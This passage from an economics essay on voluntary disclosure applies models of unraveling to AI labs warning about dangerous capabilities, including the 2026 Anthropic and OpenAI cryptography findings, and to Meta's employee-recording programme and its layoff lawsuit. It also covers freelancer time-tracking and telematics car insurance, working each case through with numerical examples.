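where K is K_H or K_L. The share of laboratories that report a hazard is therefore (b − K_H × x)/C among the advanced and (b − K_L × x)/C among the others.

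Let q be the share of laboratories with a hazard that are advanced. If q is no higher than u, warnings never provoke B. If it is higher, Ding proves that only one outcome with any warnings is possible, in which

x = b / b†, or 1 if b exceeds b†

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

The critical reward b† is the point at which B accelerates after every warning. With q = 0.6, u = 0.5, K_L = 1, K_H = 2 and C = 10, b† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 1)/0.1 = 4.

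At a reward of 2, B accelerates after half of all warnings. Advanced laboratories report 10% of their hazards and the others report 15%. Out of 1,000 laboratories with a hazard, 600 are advanced and 400 are not, and 60 of each kind report. A warning is therefore equally likely to come from either kind, and at those odds B expects the same payoff whether or not it accelerates.

No other rate would last. If B accelerated after every warning, advanced laboratories would stop reporting, and B would be chasing laboratories with no lead. If B never accelerated, both kinds would report 20% of their hazards, 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and B would want to accelerate after all. (B need not toss a coin. If A does not know how expensive acceleration is for B, the half can stand for the chance that it is cheap enough.)

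### Why silence survives

At this reward, laboratories stay silent about 88% of hazards. Reporting costs above 2 would keep 80% of laboratories silent even without a rival, and fear of B accounts for the other 8 percentage points.

In the model, these laboratories face no pressure to disclose, because silence carries no penalty. B keeps to its planned schedule when a laboratory stays silent, since most silent laboratories may have found no hazard. The most advanced laboratories are also the most reluctant to report, which reverses the order of disclosure in Grossman's model.

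If the reward is 1 or less, there may be no warnings. If B would treat any warning as proof that A is advanced, and would accelerate, then no laboratory warns, and B never sees a warning that might correct its belief. Ding considers this outcome fragile because laboratories that are not advanced lose less when B accelerates. They therefore have more reason to warn, and B should realize that an unexpected warning probably came from one of them. Real competitors may not reason this carefully, since students in the laboratory experiments often misjudged what silence meant in a much simpler setting.

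### More reward, more racing

A government that wants more warnings could pay for them or offer legal protection. In the example, this has the following effects:

| Reporting reward | Advanced laboratories that report | Other laboratories that report | All hazards reported | Warnings that trigger acceleration | Hazards followed by a warning and acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 12% | 50% | 6% |
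| 3 | 15% | 22.5% | 18% | 75% | 13.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 30% | 24% | 100% | 24% |

Raising the reward from 2 to 3 produces 50% more warnings but more than doubles the number of times B accelerates. The higher reward first attracts more advanced laboratories. If B still accelerated only half the time, about 55% of warnings would come from them, and B would gain by accelerating more often. B does so until enough of them stop issuing warnings to bring their share back to 50%.

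An official who counted the warnings and checked their technical quality would therefore see only success, with more warnings, all of them true, from the same mix of laboratories. Only B's schedule would show the extra racing. If the rival's costs vary, the mix does shift slightly towards advanced laboratories, but by less than it would if B did not react.

A legal mandate has a different effect from a subsidy. If every laboratory had to publish every hazard, 60% of the reports would come from advanced laboratories, and B would accelerate after every report. Voluntary warnings provoke B less often because some advanced laboratories don't issue them. Ding adds that a mandate might change which tests companies choose to run, the same problem that arises with searching for incidents.

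### When warnings still make accidents less likely

Suppose a warning reduces the chance of an accident by σ because defenders act on it, and acceleration raises that chance by d. Warnings then lower the risk on average if σ is greater than d × x.

If A gets nothing from outsiders for reporting, this condition always holds. A's only gain is then a lower chance of an accident that would hurt A too. Write L for A's loss in an accident and J for its commercial loss when B catches up. A laboratory that chooses to report must satisfy

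L × (σ − d × x) ≥ k + J × x

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so σ must be at least d × x. This means A would not accept a loss to report and help a competitor unless it expected the warning to prevent more accidents than the race would cause.

The guarantee no longer holds once A has another reason to speak. In Ding's numerical example, defensive action removes 3 percentage points of risk and acceleration adds 4. A reward of 2 then lowers accident risk by an average of 0.12 points per hazard, a reward of 3 leaves it unchanged, and a reward of 4 raises it by 0.24. The best reward is 1.5. A small subsidy therefore helps if A's own stake in avoiding accidents is worth less than 1.5, but a large one raises accident risk.

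Altman's remark matters here because, if Anthropic also expected its warning to attract customers or investors, its decision to speak no longer proves that speaking reduced the risk. The prospect of new business would have been part of the reward. That motive is plausible for both Anthropic and OpenAI, since Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that each was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a warning that brings in business can still be worth giving, and the flaws that Anthropic's partners found were real.

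### Telling defenders in confidence

Suppose A can also report to defenders through a confidential channel that B cannot observe. This channel reaches fewer defenders, so in the example its reward is 1.8 instead of 2. An advanced laboratory that uses it gives up 0.2 but avoids any chance of losing 2 to B. If B accelerated after more than 10% of public warnings, every advanced laboratory would use the confidential channel. Only the others would warn in public, so B would have no reason to accelerate. B's rate of acceleration therefore falls from 50% to 10%.

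Reporting also rises. Advanced laboratories now report 18% of their hazards, about two thirds of them still in public, and the others report 19%, all in public. In Ding's own example, which uses different figures, adding the channel cuts acceleration after a public warning from 61% to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. Unlike confidential reporting in aviation, which protects pilots from punishment, this channel protects a laboratory from its competitors.

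The result depends on B not seeing the report, which is realistic only if a few defenders can fix the problem themselves. For example, the maintainers of OpenBSD can repair a flaw before anyone else hears of it. But if millions of organizations have to replace their software, somebody must tell them why, and rivals will hear it too. Public warnings can then be safer despite the racing, because they reach many more defenders.

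### What Anthropic revealed directly

Ding's least realistic assumption is that a warning gives no direct information about capability. Anthropic published benchmark results with its warning. They showed a large gap between Mythos Preview and Anthropic's next-best model, and Anthropic claimed the highest scores of any model yet on several coding tasks. OpenAI therefore did not need to infer Anthropic's progress from the warning. Ding's model leaves out direct reporting, as Ding acknowledges, to isolate what rivals can infer without it.

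Putting it back makes the model predict fewer warnings. If a warning is certain to reveal that a laboratory is advanced, B always accelerates, and the laboratory reports only if k is at most b − K_H. At a reward of 2, no advanced laboratory would warn. Anthropic did warn, and it volunteered the benchmark scores. Either its reward was large compared with what it expected to lose, or it did not mind being seen as ahead.

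Being seen as ahead can even help a company. Ding notes that if one competitor's lead is too big to overcome, news of it discourages the other. Customers may also prefer the leader. The leader then has the ordinary incentive to disclose good news, and its competitors may feel pressure to disclose too. According to Axios, OpenAI said on September 1 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the most powerful abilities to trusted testers. This disclosure resembles that of the next-best sender in an unraveling chain, although OpenAI may have made it only because it was about to release the model.

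There is little evidence on whether the April warning made anyone accelerate. OpenAI expanded its program giving trusted users cybersecurity access a week later, but the program had existed since February, and Ding concludes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Giving defenders wider access also isn't racing as the model defines it. In a clearer case, from mathematics, OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. News of progress can therefore prompt a laboratory to act quickly, though in this case there was no confirmed hazard to make rushing look riskier.

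Companies can avoid singling anyone out by warning together. In August, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported on an open letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies said that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Rivals could not tell from the letter which signatory, if any, had the most dangerous model, but defenders also learned little about what to fix.

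### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI told the government first when their unreleased models found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic had been more open about earlier results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. At the end of November, it published a theoretical attack on two post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) explained that this attack beats existing methods only at key sizes much larger than those in use.

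The public learned of the more serious findings in stages. On December 2 the US National Security Agency told operators of the government's most sensitive networks, which it protects, to move quickly to post-quantum algorithms. It mentioned discoveries by AI companies but did not name the companies or the algorithms (NSA, 2026). Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA and two other federal offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

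Eight companies endorsed the advice that day, including Google, Microsoft and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed there had been a private briefing. *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reports that Prince told administrators to assume the problem affected RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, the two methods behind most secure web traffic and online banking.

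On December 5 the two laboratories identified themselves. In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published, they said they had found the weaknesses separately, reported them promptly and consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". The findings had no connection to the November papers, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name any algorithms and withheld their methods and exact discovery timelines.

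Withholding the details hurt the companies, although the harm did not come from competitors. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) described how the lack of information led to dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The joint statement then addressed the worst of these fears. This looks like one round of unraveling, in which people assumed the worst about what was withheld and the companies disclosed a little more to correct them. The unraveling stopped there because naming the algorithms might help attackers. People who still assume the worst may be wrong, since a company would have this reason to keep quiet about a modest weakness as well as a disastrous one.

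### What rivals can learn from a partial disclosure

The joint statement gives little detail about method, but other laboratories can learn from it that the search can succeed. Two groups working separately used existing models to find weaknesses. The problem lies in underlying mathematics that the post-quantum standards do not share, which leaves fewer places to look, and Prince's advice narrows the search further. If a rumour was enough to get OpenAI working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a confirmed result could easily start a similar search in cryptography.

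The two companies left out the timelines, which would have shown which of them reached the capabilities first and how long it took. A rival would need that information to judge their lead. The companies also announced the findings together, so neither used them to claim an advantage over the other. The stated reason for the restrictions was security, but the restrictions would suit laboratories worried about competitors just as well.

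The confidential channel worked for a time, giving the government and several large companies a chance to prepare. But replacing the internet's cryptography requires action by almost everyone who uses it, so the NSA had to announce publicly that a discovery existed. Some of the companies that endorsed the NSA's advice also compete with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI.

### Whether a third laboratory could stay silent

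If another laboratory now finds a similar weakness, outsiders have more reason than before to suspect it, because two of its competitors found such weaknesses while testing their models. But silence is poor evidence of a weakness, just as it is of an incident. Suspicion may not hurt the laboratory much either, because it implies that its models are as good as the leaders'. Customers are therefore unlikely to force disclosure just by inferring a weakness from silence.

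A second public warning would also achieve less than the first, because defenders have already been told what to do. The exception would be a warning about a practical attack on the post-quantum standards that everyone is now moving to. Defenders would badly need that warning, and silence would be much harder to excuse.

The US government is better able than the public to obtain a report from a laboratory. None of the three state laws clearly covers a mathematical discovery that has harmed nobody, but an American laboratory depends on the government in many other ways and now has a precedent for reporting privately. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, cites a Reuters report of December 6 that the NSA has already halted AI cryptography research at the laboratories and proposed rules for future work. If those rules require laboratories to report their findings, telling the government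 will no longer be voluntary, but if they mainly restrict research, there may be fewer findings to report. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, argues that stopping the research is unwise and will not work.

A laboratory outside the United States faces none of this pressure. It could stay silent, or tell only its own government, which might prefer to use the weakness for spying.

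## Monitoring at work: Meta's recording of employees' computer use

AI developers also want information from other people, including their own staff. In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it would record how they used their work computers. It wanted the recordings to train AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves. At first nobody could refuse. By September Meta had suspended the recording and indicated that taking part would be optional if it resumed. This is the reverse of unraveling, in which people start out free to refuse but later hardly anyone can do so without being worse off.

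### From no opt-out to suspension

Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reported that the software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. It covered more than 200 applications and websites and could pick up emails, chat messages, browsing history and code changes, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*.

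When an employee asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop". Gmail was among the approved applications, so Bosworth suggested that worried staff avoid checking personal email at work. Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews. The same week, it confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

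The software asked employees for consent, but heise's *After protests* reported that this consent was required. Some employees kept ignoring the request, and others found ways to disable the program through their device settings.

Meta did not install the software in Europe because of privacy law and worker protections there. But HR Grapevine (2026) reported that the tool would capture emails and direct messages sent to American employees, wherever the sender was. Meta said it had told staff abroad that this could happen.

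In May, employees left flyers in meeting rooms and restrooms at several American offices that called Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and asked colleagues to sign a petition. The flyers cited the National Labor Relations Act, which protects American workers who organize for better conditions, according to The Next Web (2026). More than 1,500 people had signed the petition by the time Meta made its first concessions, around the start of June.

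Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI division, announced the changes in a memo. Employees could now pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time. They could apply for a full exemption if they worked remotely with limited bandwidth, regularly handled sensitive information, or could not easily keep a laptop charged (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*). Employees who simply objected to the recording did not qualify. Meta also said it would summarize activity instead of storing the exact words typed, and that only a few engineers could see the raw data.

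Later in June, an engineer discovered that data from the programme was open to people across the company. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that a security notice described exposed employee data in 45,000 database tables, including private conversations and "people and performance data". Meta said it had no indication that any employee had looked at the data improperly, but it halted the recording.

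The latest account is Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), from mid-September. The programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and the petition had passed 1,800 signatures. Meta had not said whether it ever trained a model on the data it had collected.

Meta added the pause button after the protest and suspended the recording after the data exposure. Nothing suggests that individual refusals changed the policy. The signatures amounted to only about 2% of Meta's worldwide workforce, although the share must have been higher among American staff, the only ones with the software on their computers.

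### Why Meta wanted everyone's data

Meta had a plausible reason to collect the data. Its models could write code but struggled with ordinary computer use, such as choosing from a dropdown menu. Models learn little about such tasks from internet text. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence team, said in 2024 that for many abilities "the biggest blocker is actually a lack of data". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that models improve by "watching really smart people do things".

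A company with this aim may worry that volunteers will not be typical. If the people with the most complicated work opt out, the agent learns mostly from the rest. But Meta accepted some of that bias when it exempted people who handle sensitive information. It could also have paid for demonstrations. In 2025 it had spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, which built its business on collecting such data from contractors. Contractors may not do the same work as Meta's engineers, but Meta could have offered its own staff a bonus for taking part. Some would probably have refused at any price, as a sixth of subjects did in Benndorf and Normann's experiment.

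Other employers monitor staff for different reasons. A business that pays for remote work by the hour may want to check that people worked those hours, and a bank may need to know who opened a customer's file. A delivery company tracks its couriers by GPS partly to tell customers when a parcel will arrive. Monitoring can also protect an employee against a false accusation.

The purpose of monitoring affects how much an employer loses by letting staff opt out. If the purpose is to collect AI training data and a tenth of the staff opt out, the company loses about a tenth of its data and has no obvious reason to think worse of those who left. If it is to check who is working, the people who opt out may be the ones the employer most wants to watch. Given its stated purpose, Meta would therefore have lost relatively little by allowing an opt-out. Its flat refusal in April came from its bargaining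 power over its employees.

### What a manager could infer from an opt-out

Once a company lets employees opt out of being recorded, managers may draw conclusions about those who do. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees do much less work than they appear to. Managers can see who is not recorded but not why, so what they should conclude about any one of these people depends on who else is not recorded.

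| Arrangement | Diligent employees not recorded | Idle employees not recorded | Chance that an unrecorded employee is idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for practical reasons only | 80 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 20% |
| Anyone may opt out, but few do | 80 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 56% |
| Recording is off by default, and most leave it off | 560 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 24% |

Exemptions for practical reasons, such as a slow internet connection, have nothing to do with how hard someone works, so they leave the manager's estimate at the initial 20%. Meta's June exemptions were largely of this kind. They give good protection, but only to employees who qualify.

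In this example, a general right to opt out exposes the people who use it to much more suspicion, even though it appears more generous. Eighty diligent employees who dislike being recorded end up in a group where more than half of the members are idle. If they foresee this, some of them will accept the recording, and unraveling begins. This can happen only after the employer has made monitoring optional.

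Turning the recording off by default protects people better because not being recorded is then normal, but some pressure remains. Of the 260 employees who switch the recording on, only 20 (8%) are idle. A manager who notices this and favours those employees gives the others a reason to switch it on too.

A manager can't make this inference without learning who opted out. A company could have a separate team handle the requests and keep the names from everyone involved in pay, promotion and dismissal. This should be feasible for a training programme, since engineers can train a model without knowing whose mouse movements they are using. It is unclear whether managers at Meta would have seen their own employees' exemption requests.

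A 30-minute pause raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. It covers about 6% of an eight-hour day, and anyone with access to the data could see when it began and ended. A pause reveals little about an employee if most people use the button to check their bank accounts, but it makes the employee stand out if only a few people ever use it.

Employees also had to trust that the recordings would never reach their performance reviews. Zuckerberg said that nobody was using them for surveillance or to track performance, but employees could not verify this. The data exposure made his claim harder to believe, because if the whole company could open the tables, managers could too, though this does not show that any manager used them. Removing names before storing the data would protect employees better, but imperfectly, because emails and chat messages often reveal who wrote them.

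Meta can also record an exempt employee's words on colleagues' computers. If it records nine of the employee's ten closest colleagues, it can still capture most of what the employee writes to them. An individual opt-out therefore prevents recording on the employee's own computer but protects only part of their conversations.

### What layoffs do to the choice

Even slight suspicion of employees who opt out of monitoring can cost them much more when the company is cutting jobs. Suppose losing a job costs an employee half a year's pay, and managers' slight wariness makes people who opt out a fifth more likely to be dismissed than everyone else. In a normal year, when 1% of staff lose their jobs, opting out raises the risk from 1% to 1.2%, an expected cost of 0.1% of a year's pay. When the company is cutting 10% of staff, opting out raises the risk from 10% to 12%, an expected cost of 1% of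 a year's pay.

Managers think no worse of anyone than before, but their distrust is now ten times as costly. For an employee who would lose two years' pay, the cost is 4%. Employees who only fear that managers hold opting out against them have the same reason to stay in as those who know it.

Meta's employees had no choice about being recorded in April, so there was no decision for the layoffs to distort. By the time Meta introduced the pause button, it had begun telling people that they had lost their jobs. But Platformer had found employees who expected much larger cuts to follow, which could have discouraged some people from applying for an exemption.

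### The lawsuit over activity data

Twenty-six of the employees facing dismissal sued Meta on July 13, alleging that it had used AI systems to choose them. All had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists systems named in the complaint, including productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history and messages, as well as dashboards showing how much each employee used AI.

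The employees say the systems kept scoring them while they were away. CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* quotes their argument that someone on leave cannot accumulate many of these scores. For example, in a 20-week period, an employee might work 15 weeks, averaging 60 points a week, and spend the other five on leave. The average stays at 60 if the system leaves out the weeks of leave, but falls to 45 if it counts them as zero, which is below that of a colleague who worked all 20 weeks and averaged 50.

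These employees had no evidence to disclose for five weeks. A careful receiver would know that leave is an innocent reason for silence. Filling the gap with zeros amounts to assuming the worst, as the buyers do in Grossman's apple example, but without their justification. The same thing could happen to people who pause a recording or get an exemption. An opt-out is safe only if the employer's systems mark the data as missing instead of recording zeros.

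Meta denies the allegations. In a sworn declaration, Linh Doan, a human resources director, said that business leaders made the selections using neutral criteria such as job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location and skills. Doan also said that AI made none of the decisions and that nobody was selected because of leave or disability. The disagreement may partly be about the performance ratings. The employees say that Meta's review tools used AI, and people could have made every decision while still relying on ratings that software helped to produce.

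The link to the Model Capability Initiative is uncertain. The complaint describes similar data, but Meta announced the initiative to staff only about a month before it began notifying people in May. For most employees, the initiative could have supplied only a few weeks of records. The other systems named in the complaint may have had records going back much further.

On July 17 Judge William Orrick refused to halt the dismissals. He found that the employees had raised "serious questions going to the merits", but that back pay or damages could later cover most of their losses. Four of the employees held visas sponsored by Meta and would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Orrick wrote that this harm was probably irreparable and ordered Meta to explain how it had selected them, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected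 Termination*.

Orrick was more sceptical at a hearing on August 24. The judge was not persuaded that the employees were likely to win and thought their claims probably belonged in arbitration, where they could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*).

Arbitration could settle the claims without other employees learning whether Meta kept its promise about the data. The employees had signed agreements to resolve disputes privately and one by one, as most American workers have. Orrick observed that they "were not in the rooms where it happened". In BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (2026), the lawyer Christine Webber says that someone who proves in arbitration that a system discriminates cannot share that proof with colleagues. Later employees would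 then have to decide whether to trust a similar promise without knowing whether Meta had kept this one.

### When freelancers choose to be watched

Freelancers who find work online sometimes have a reason to want monitoring. A client who hires a stranger by the hour cannot see whether they are working, and a newcomer has no reputation to reassure the client. If the newcomer can turn on a time-tracker that logs activity and sends screenshots, the client can rely on that record instead.

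Suppose 100 new freelancers offer the same service. Half of them work every hour they bill, which is worth $40 an hour to a client, and half work only 30 minutes of each hour, which is worth $20. Clients who cannot tell them apart pay $30. Now 40 of the 50 honest freelancers switch on a tracker and earn $40. The untracked group is left with ten honest freelancers and 50 who overcharge, so clients cut its pay to the average value of its work, about $23 an hour.

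An honest freelancer who minds the tracker as much as losing $5 an hour is better off using it, with the equivalent of $35 an hour instead of the $30 they had when nobody was tracked. One who minds it as much as losing $12 an hour also switches it on, because $28 is better than the $23 clients pay untracked freelancers, but was happier when nobody had a tracker. The ten who remain untracked must mind it more than losing about $17 an hour, which is what they now give up to protect their privacy, since clients pay them $23 for work worth $40.

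Newcomers should gain the most from this. Freelancers with many good reviews have already shown they are reliable, so clients have less reason to be suspicious when they decline monitoring. A platform can also reward monitoring itself, for instance by guaranteeing payment only for tracked hours. Freelancers would then have a reason to accept monitoring even if clients drew no conclusions from a refusal.

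The record is imperfect proof. A tracker can show that a mouse moved for an hour, but not that the work was good, and a dishonest freelancer can keep a mouse moving without working. When the client can easily judge the finished product, a fixed price for the job avoids the problem without monitoring.

Meta's employees could not use the recording as a signal in this way, because Meta recorded everyone and said that managers would not see the results. Under an optional programme, employees might volunteer to show enthusiasm for AI, especially if they believe, as the lawsuit alleges, that Meta scores them on how much they use it. They could also refuse, which compulsory recording does not allow, but refusing could make them look less enthusiastic than colleagues who volunteered.

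### Deciding as a workforce

In August 2026 the British government began consulting on whether it needed new rules on monitoring at work. The consultation, which closed on September 30, covered keystroke logging, biometric checks, productivity scores and software that makes decisions about staff. Ministers were considering non-binding guidance, a formal code of practice or a law. TechRadar's *UK government could force bosses to consult employees* reported that employers might have to involve their staff before introducing such tools.

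An employer who must consult staff has to explain the plan and listen to objections but can still go ahead, whereas if the employer needs their agreement, staff or their representatives can block the plan. TechRadar's report uses both ideas, and how much power a new rule gave workers would depend largely on which one it required. Even consultation would have made a difference at Meta, where employees were asking basic questions about privacy after the company had decided.

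Unlike individual opt-in, collective consent produces one answer for everybody. In a secret vote, employees can object without revealing anything about themselves, and managers cannot hold the result against one person. If the workforce refuses, that also addresses the problem of shared conversations, since no colleague's computer is recording.

Individual decisions and a vote can lead to opposite results even when people's preferences are the same. Suppose the senders in the earlier example are workers, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and being monitored costs each of them 10. If each decides alone, the 80% with quality above 20 end up accepting monitoring. But if nobody were monitored, everyone would receive 50, so only workers with quality above 60 are better off with monitoring. The other 60% would do better to vote to forbid it, including half of those who would accept it when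 deciding alone.

A vote can also go against a minority. Suppose nine workers out of ten have a quality of 60 and the tenth has a quality of 10, so that all receive 55 without monitoring. If monitoring costs each worker only 2, the nine would prefer it because they would receive 58, but the tenth would lose most of their pay. That may be fair if the tenth worker is idle, but less so if the low figure reflects a disability the software does not account for. A majority vote also does not help someone with an unusually strong objection to monitoring, so a workforce that accepts it may still need to allow individual exemptions.

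Forbidding monitoring would also hurt some people. In the first example, the workers above 60 would lose a chance to prove themselves, and a new freelancer might lose the only evidence they have. Employers would also wait longer for tools that could have legitimate uses. In the consultation, the British government said it wanted the country to adopt AI faster than any other G7 member, and to manage the change fairly and carefully.

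Representatives can also negotiate terms that one employee could hardly obtain, such as having a separate team handle exemptions, deleting recordings after a fixed period, and having an outside auditor check whether the company has used the data in performance reviews or layoff decisions. The employees suing Meta may be able to ask for an audit in arbitration, but only after losing their jobs. An agreement made before the recording began could have required one from the start, with results open to the whole workforce.

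## Car insurance that watches the driver

For about two decades, car insurers have offered lower premiums to drivers who let them record how they drive, a practice the industry calls telematics. A device in the car or an app on the phone logs details such as speed, braking and time of day, and the insurer turns the log into a score.

Car insurance seems well suited to unraveling. Every driver has evidence to show, and it is hard to fake. Insurers also learn from claims what unmonitored drivers actually cost, while most students in the guessing game never got that kind of feedback. Yet the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025) found that only 13% of policies in the state were in a monitoring programme in 2023.

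### One insurer's offer to new customers

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied the first major American programme of this kind. This Jin is not the one who ran the guessing game. They had records from 2012 to 2016 for more than a million drivers in 22 states, all customers of one large, unnamed insurer. They also worked out what the insurer's five main rivals in each state would have charged the same people. To estimate how drivers choose, they used data on 283,000 customers in three neighbouring midwestern states.

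The insurer made the offer only to new customers, before they saw its prices. Those who accepted got an average discount of 4.6% on their first six months, regardless of how they drove. They plugged a small device into the car for 100 to 150 days of driving, and it beeped when they did something that hurt their score, such as braking hard. The insurer then adjusted the renewal price, and the adjustment carried over into later renewals. Drivers knew what the device tracked and the average renewal discount, but not how the insurer calculated their own discount.

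In the three states, about 15% of eligible customers accepted monitoring and finished. Of those who started, 27% quit, nearly all in the first two months, when they could see their projected discount and leave without a penalty. Those who quit were about as risky as people who had refused at the start, filing only 4% fewer claims, even though they had seen their projected discount before deciding to leave.

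### Safer drivers and safer driving

Monitored drivers could have fewer accidents because safer drivers are more likely to accept monitoring, or because people drive more carefully when monitored. Only the first explanation gives an insurer a reason to infer that drivers who refuse were less safe to begin with.

Jin and Vasserman separated the two by following the same people after the device was removed. In the first six months, monitored drivers filed 0.014 fewer claims each than comparable unmonitored drivers, when the average driver filed about 0.05. Once monitoring ended, their claims rose by 0.009 relative to the unmonitored group. So about 64% of the original gap came from more careful driving, and the rest came from differences between the drivers who accepted monitoring and those who didn't. After adjusting to a full six months of monitoring, they estimated that drivers were about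 30% safer while the device was in the car. They had no claims data from before these people became customers, but their model implies that the monitored group would have been 21% safer than the unmonitored group even without the device.

A driver's score predicted later claims better than the decision to accept monitoring did. In the six months after monitoring, the best-scoring fifth of monitored drivers had 60% fewer claims than drivers who refused monitoring, while the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more. Some drivers volunteered evidence that counted against them, which suggests that they misjudged their own driving or wanted the joining discount.

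Insurers' figures often don't separate monitoring's effect on driving from the tendency of safer drivers to accept monitoring. Allstate has said that customers who choose its monitoring app are 25% less likely to have a severe collision, but that could be true even if the app changed nobody's driving. Swift (2026), in *Ageas motor head unconvinced telematics improves behaviour*, reported that senior British motor underwriters disagreed about how much monitoring affects drivers. The American estimate also applies only to people who accepted monitoring, and those who refused may be less able or willing to change.

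### How large the penalty for silence was

The insurer quoted drivers who refused monitoring the same base price as everyone else, and did not raise that price when it introduced the programme. These drivers missed a discount, but they faced no penalty of the kind that drives unraveling. Jin and Vasserman attribute this mainly to state regulators who disliked any price increase.

By the study's figures, the evidence would have justified a penalty of only about $11 a year for refusing monitoring. The average driver's liability claims, for harm to other people and their property, cost the insurer about $328 a year. If 15% of customers are monitored and are 21% safer than the rest, the refusers are only about 3% riskier than the average customer, because most refusers are ordinary drivers.

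However, the researchers estimate that the average driver minds being monitored as much as losing $93, or 12% of a year's premium. This disclosure cost may combine concern for privacy, the effort of driving carefully, the bother of the device and mistaken beliefs about the programme, which the researchers cannot separate with their data. Riskier drivers mind monitoring more, so the people who accept it are safer than one would expect from the discounts alone.

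The rewards were modest by comparison. On the average six-month liability premium of $380, the joining discount was worth about $17 and the average renewal discount of 7% was worth about $27 in the next six months, for a total of $44 in the first year. A second year would add about $53 and bring the total above $93, but the model assumes that drivers look only one year ahead. If the drivers who declined look further ahead, they must dislike monitoring more than the model estimates, because they turned down a larger reward.

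### Why the market did not unravel

Jin and Vasserman argue that competition and drivers' dislike of monitoring together prevented unraveling. A rough calculation suggests that the dislike alone would not have been enough.

Suppose that drivers who look alike to the insurer have expected claims spread evenly from $0 to $656 a year, that monitoring reveals each driver's figure exactly, and that everyone pays what they are expected to cost. Low claims are the good news here, so drivers below some threshold T accept monitoring and those above it refuse. The driver at the threshold is indifferent between paying T and being monitored, and paying the average cost of the refusers:

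T + 93 = (T + 656) / 2

The solution is T = 470, so 72% of drivers accept. But if the insurer keeps the price for refusers at $328 regardless of who refuses, only drivers below 328 − 93 = 235 accept, which is 36%. A narrower spread of risk lowers both percentages.

| Expected claims per year | Share accepting if refusers pay their true average cost | Share accepting if refusers' price stays at $328 |
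|---|---|---|
| $0 to $656 | 72% | 36% |
| $164 to $492 | 43% | 22% |

If the insurer keeps the price fixed for drivers who refuse monitoring, half as many drivers accept it, whatever the spread. The spreads are invented, but the lower right figure is closest to the 15% who accepted in the study. The chain seems to have stopped after its first step because the insurer never took the second, which was to raise the price for drivers who refused.

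Competition made that second step risky. A driver who faces a surcharge for refusing monitoring can switch to a rival that has never asked about it and so cannot penalize them for refusing. In one state, one rival's average quote for the cheapest cover was $263, compared with this insurer's $335. Most drivers do not compare prices, and the average customer misses out on savings of about $284 a year by staying with the same insurer, but a surcharge gives them a reason to look elsewhere.

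The researchers also simulated what the insurer would do if regulators let it set the most profitable prices while rivals kept theirs fixed. It would rely mainly on a discount of 22.1%, about $84, for drivers who joined the monitoring program. Drivers who refused would pay a surcharge of only 2.7%, about $10 on the first six months.

### When a discount becomes a surcharge

In that simulation, a driver who refuses monitoring pays about $94 more than one who accepts, but only $10 more than they would have paid without the programme. Measuring the penalty for refusing therefore requires comparing the refuser's price with what it would have been if nobody were monitored, rather than with the price for drivers who accept.

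A discount for accepting monitoring can come to act as a surcharge for refusing it. Suppose an insurer charges drivers what they cost, and has equal numbers of safe drivers who cost $600 a year, medium-risk ones who cost $800 and risky ones who cost $1,000. Without monitoring, everyone pays $800. If the safe drivers accept monitoring, they pay $600, and the remaining drivers cost $900 on average. The insurer raises its standard price to $900 and advertises a discount of up to $300. Drivers who refuse monitoring now pay $100 more than before, although their bills don't list a surcharge.

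A middling driver who dislikes monitoring as much as losing $93 now accepts it to save $100. That driver ends up paying $800, the same as at the start, but with a device in the car. The standard price rises to $1,000, so the insurer can truthfully call $800 a 20% discount.

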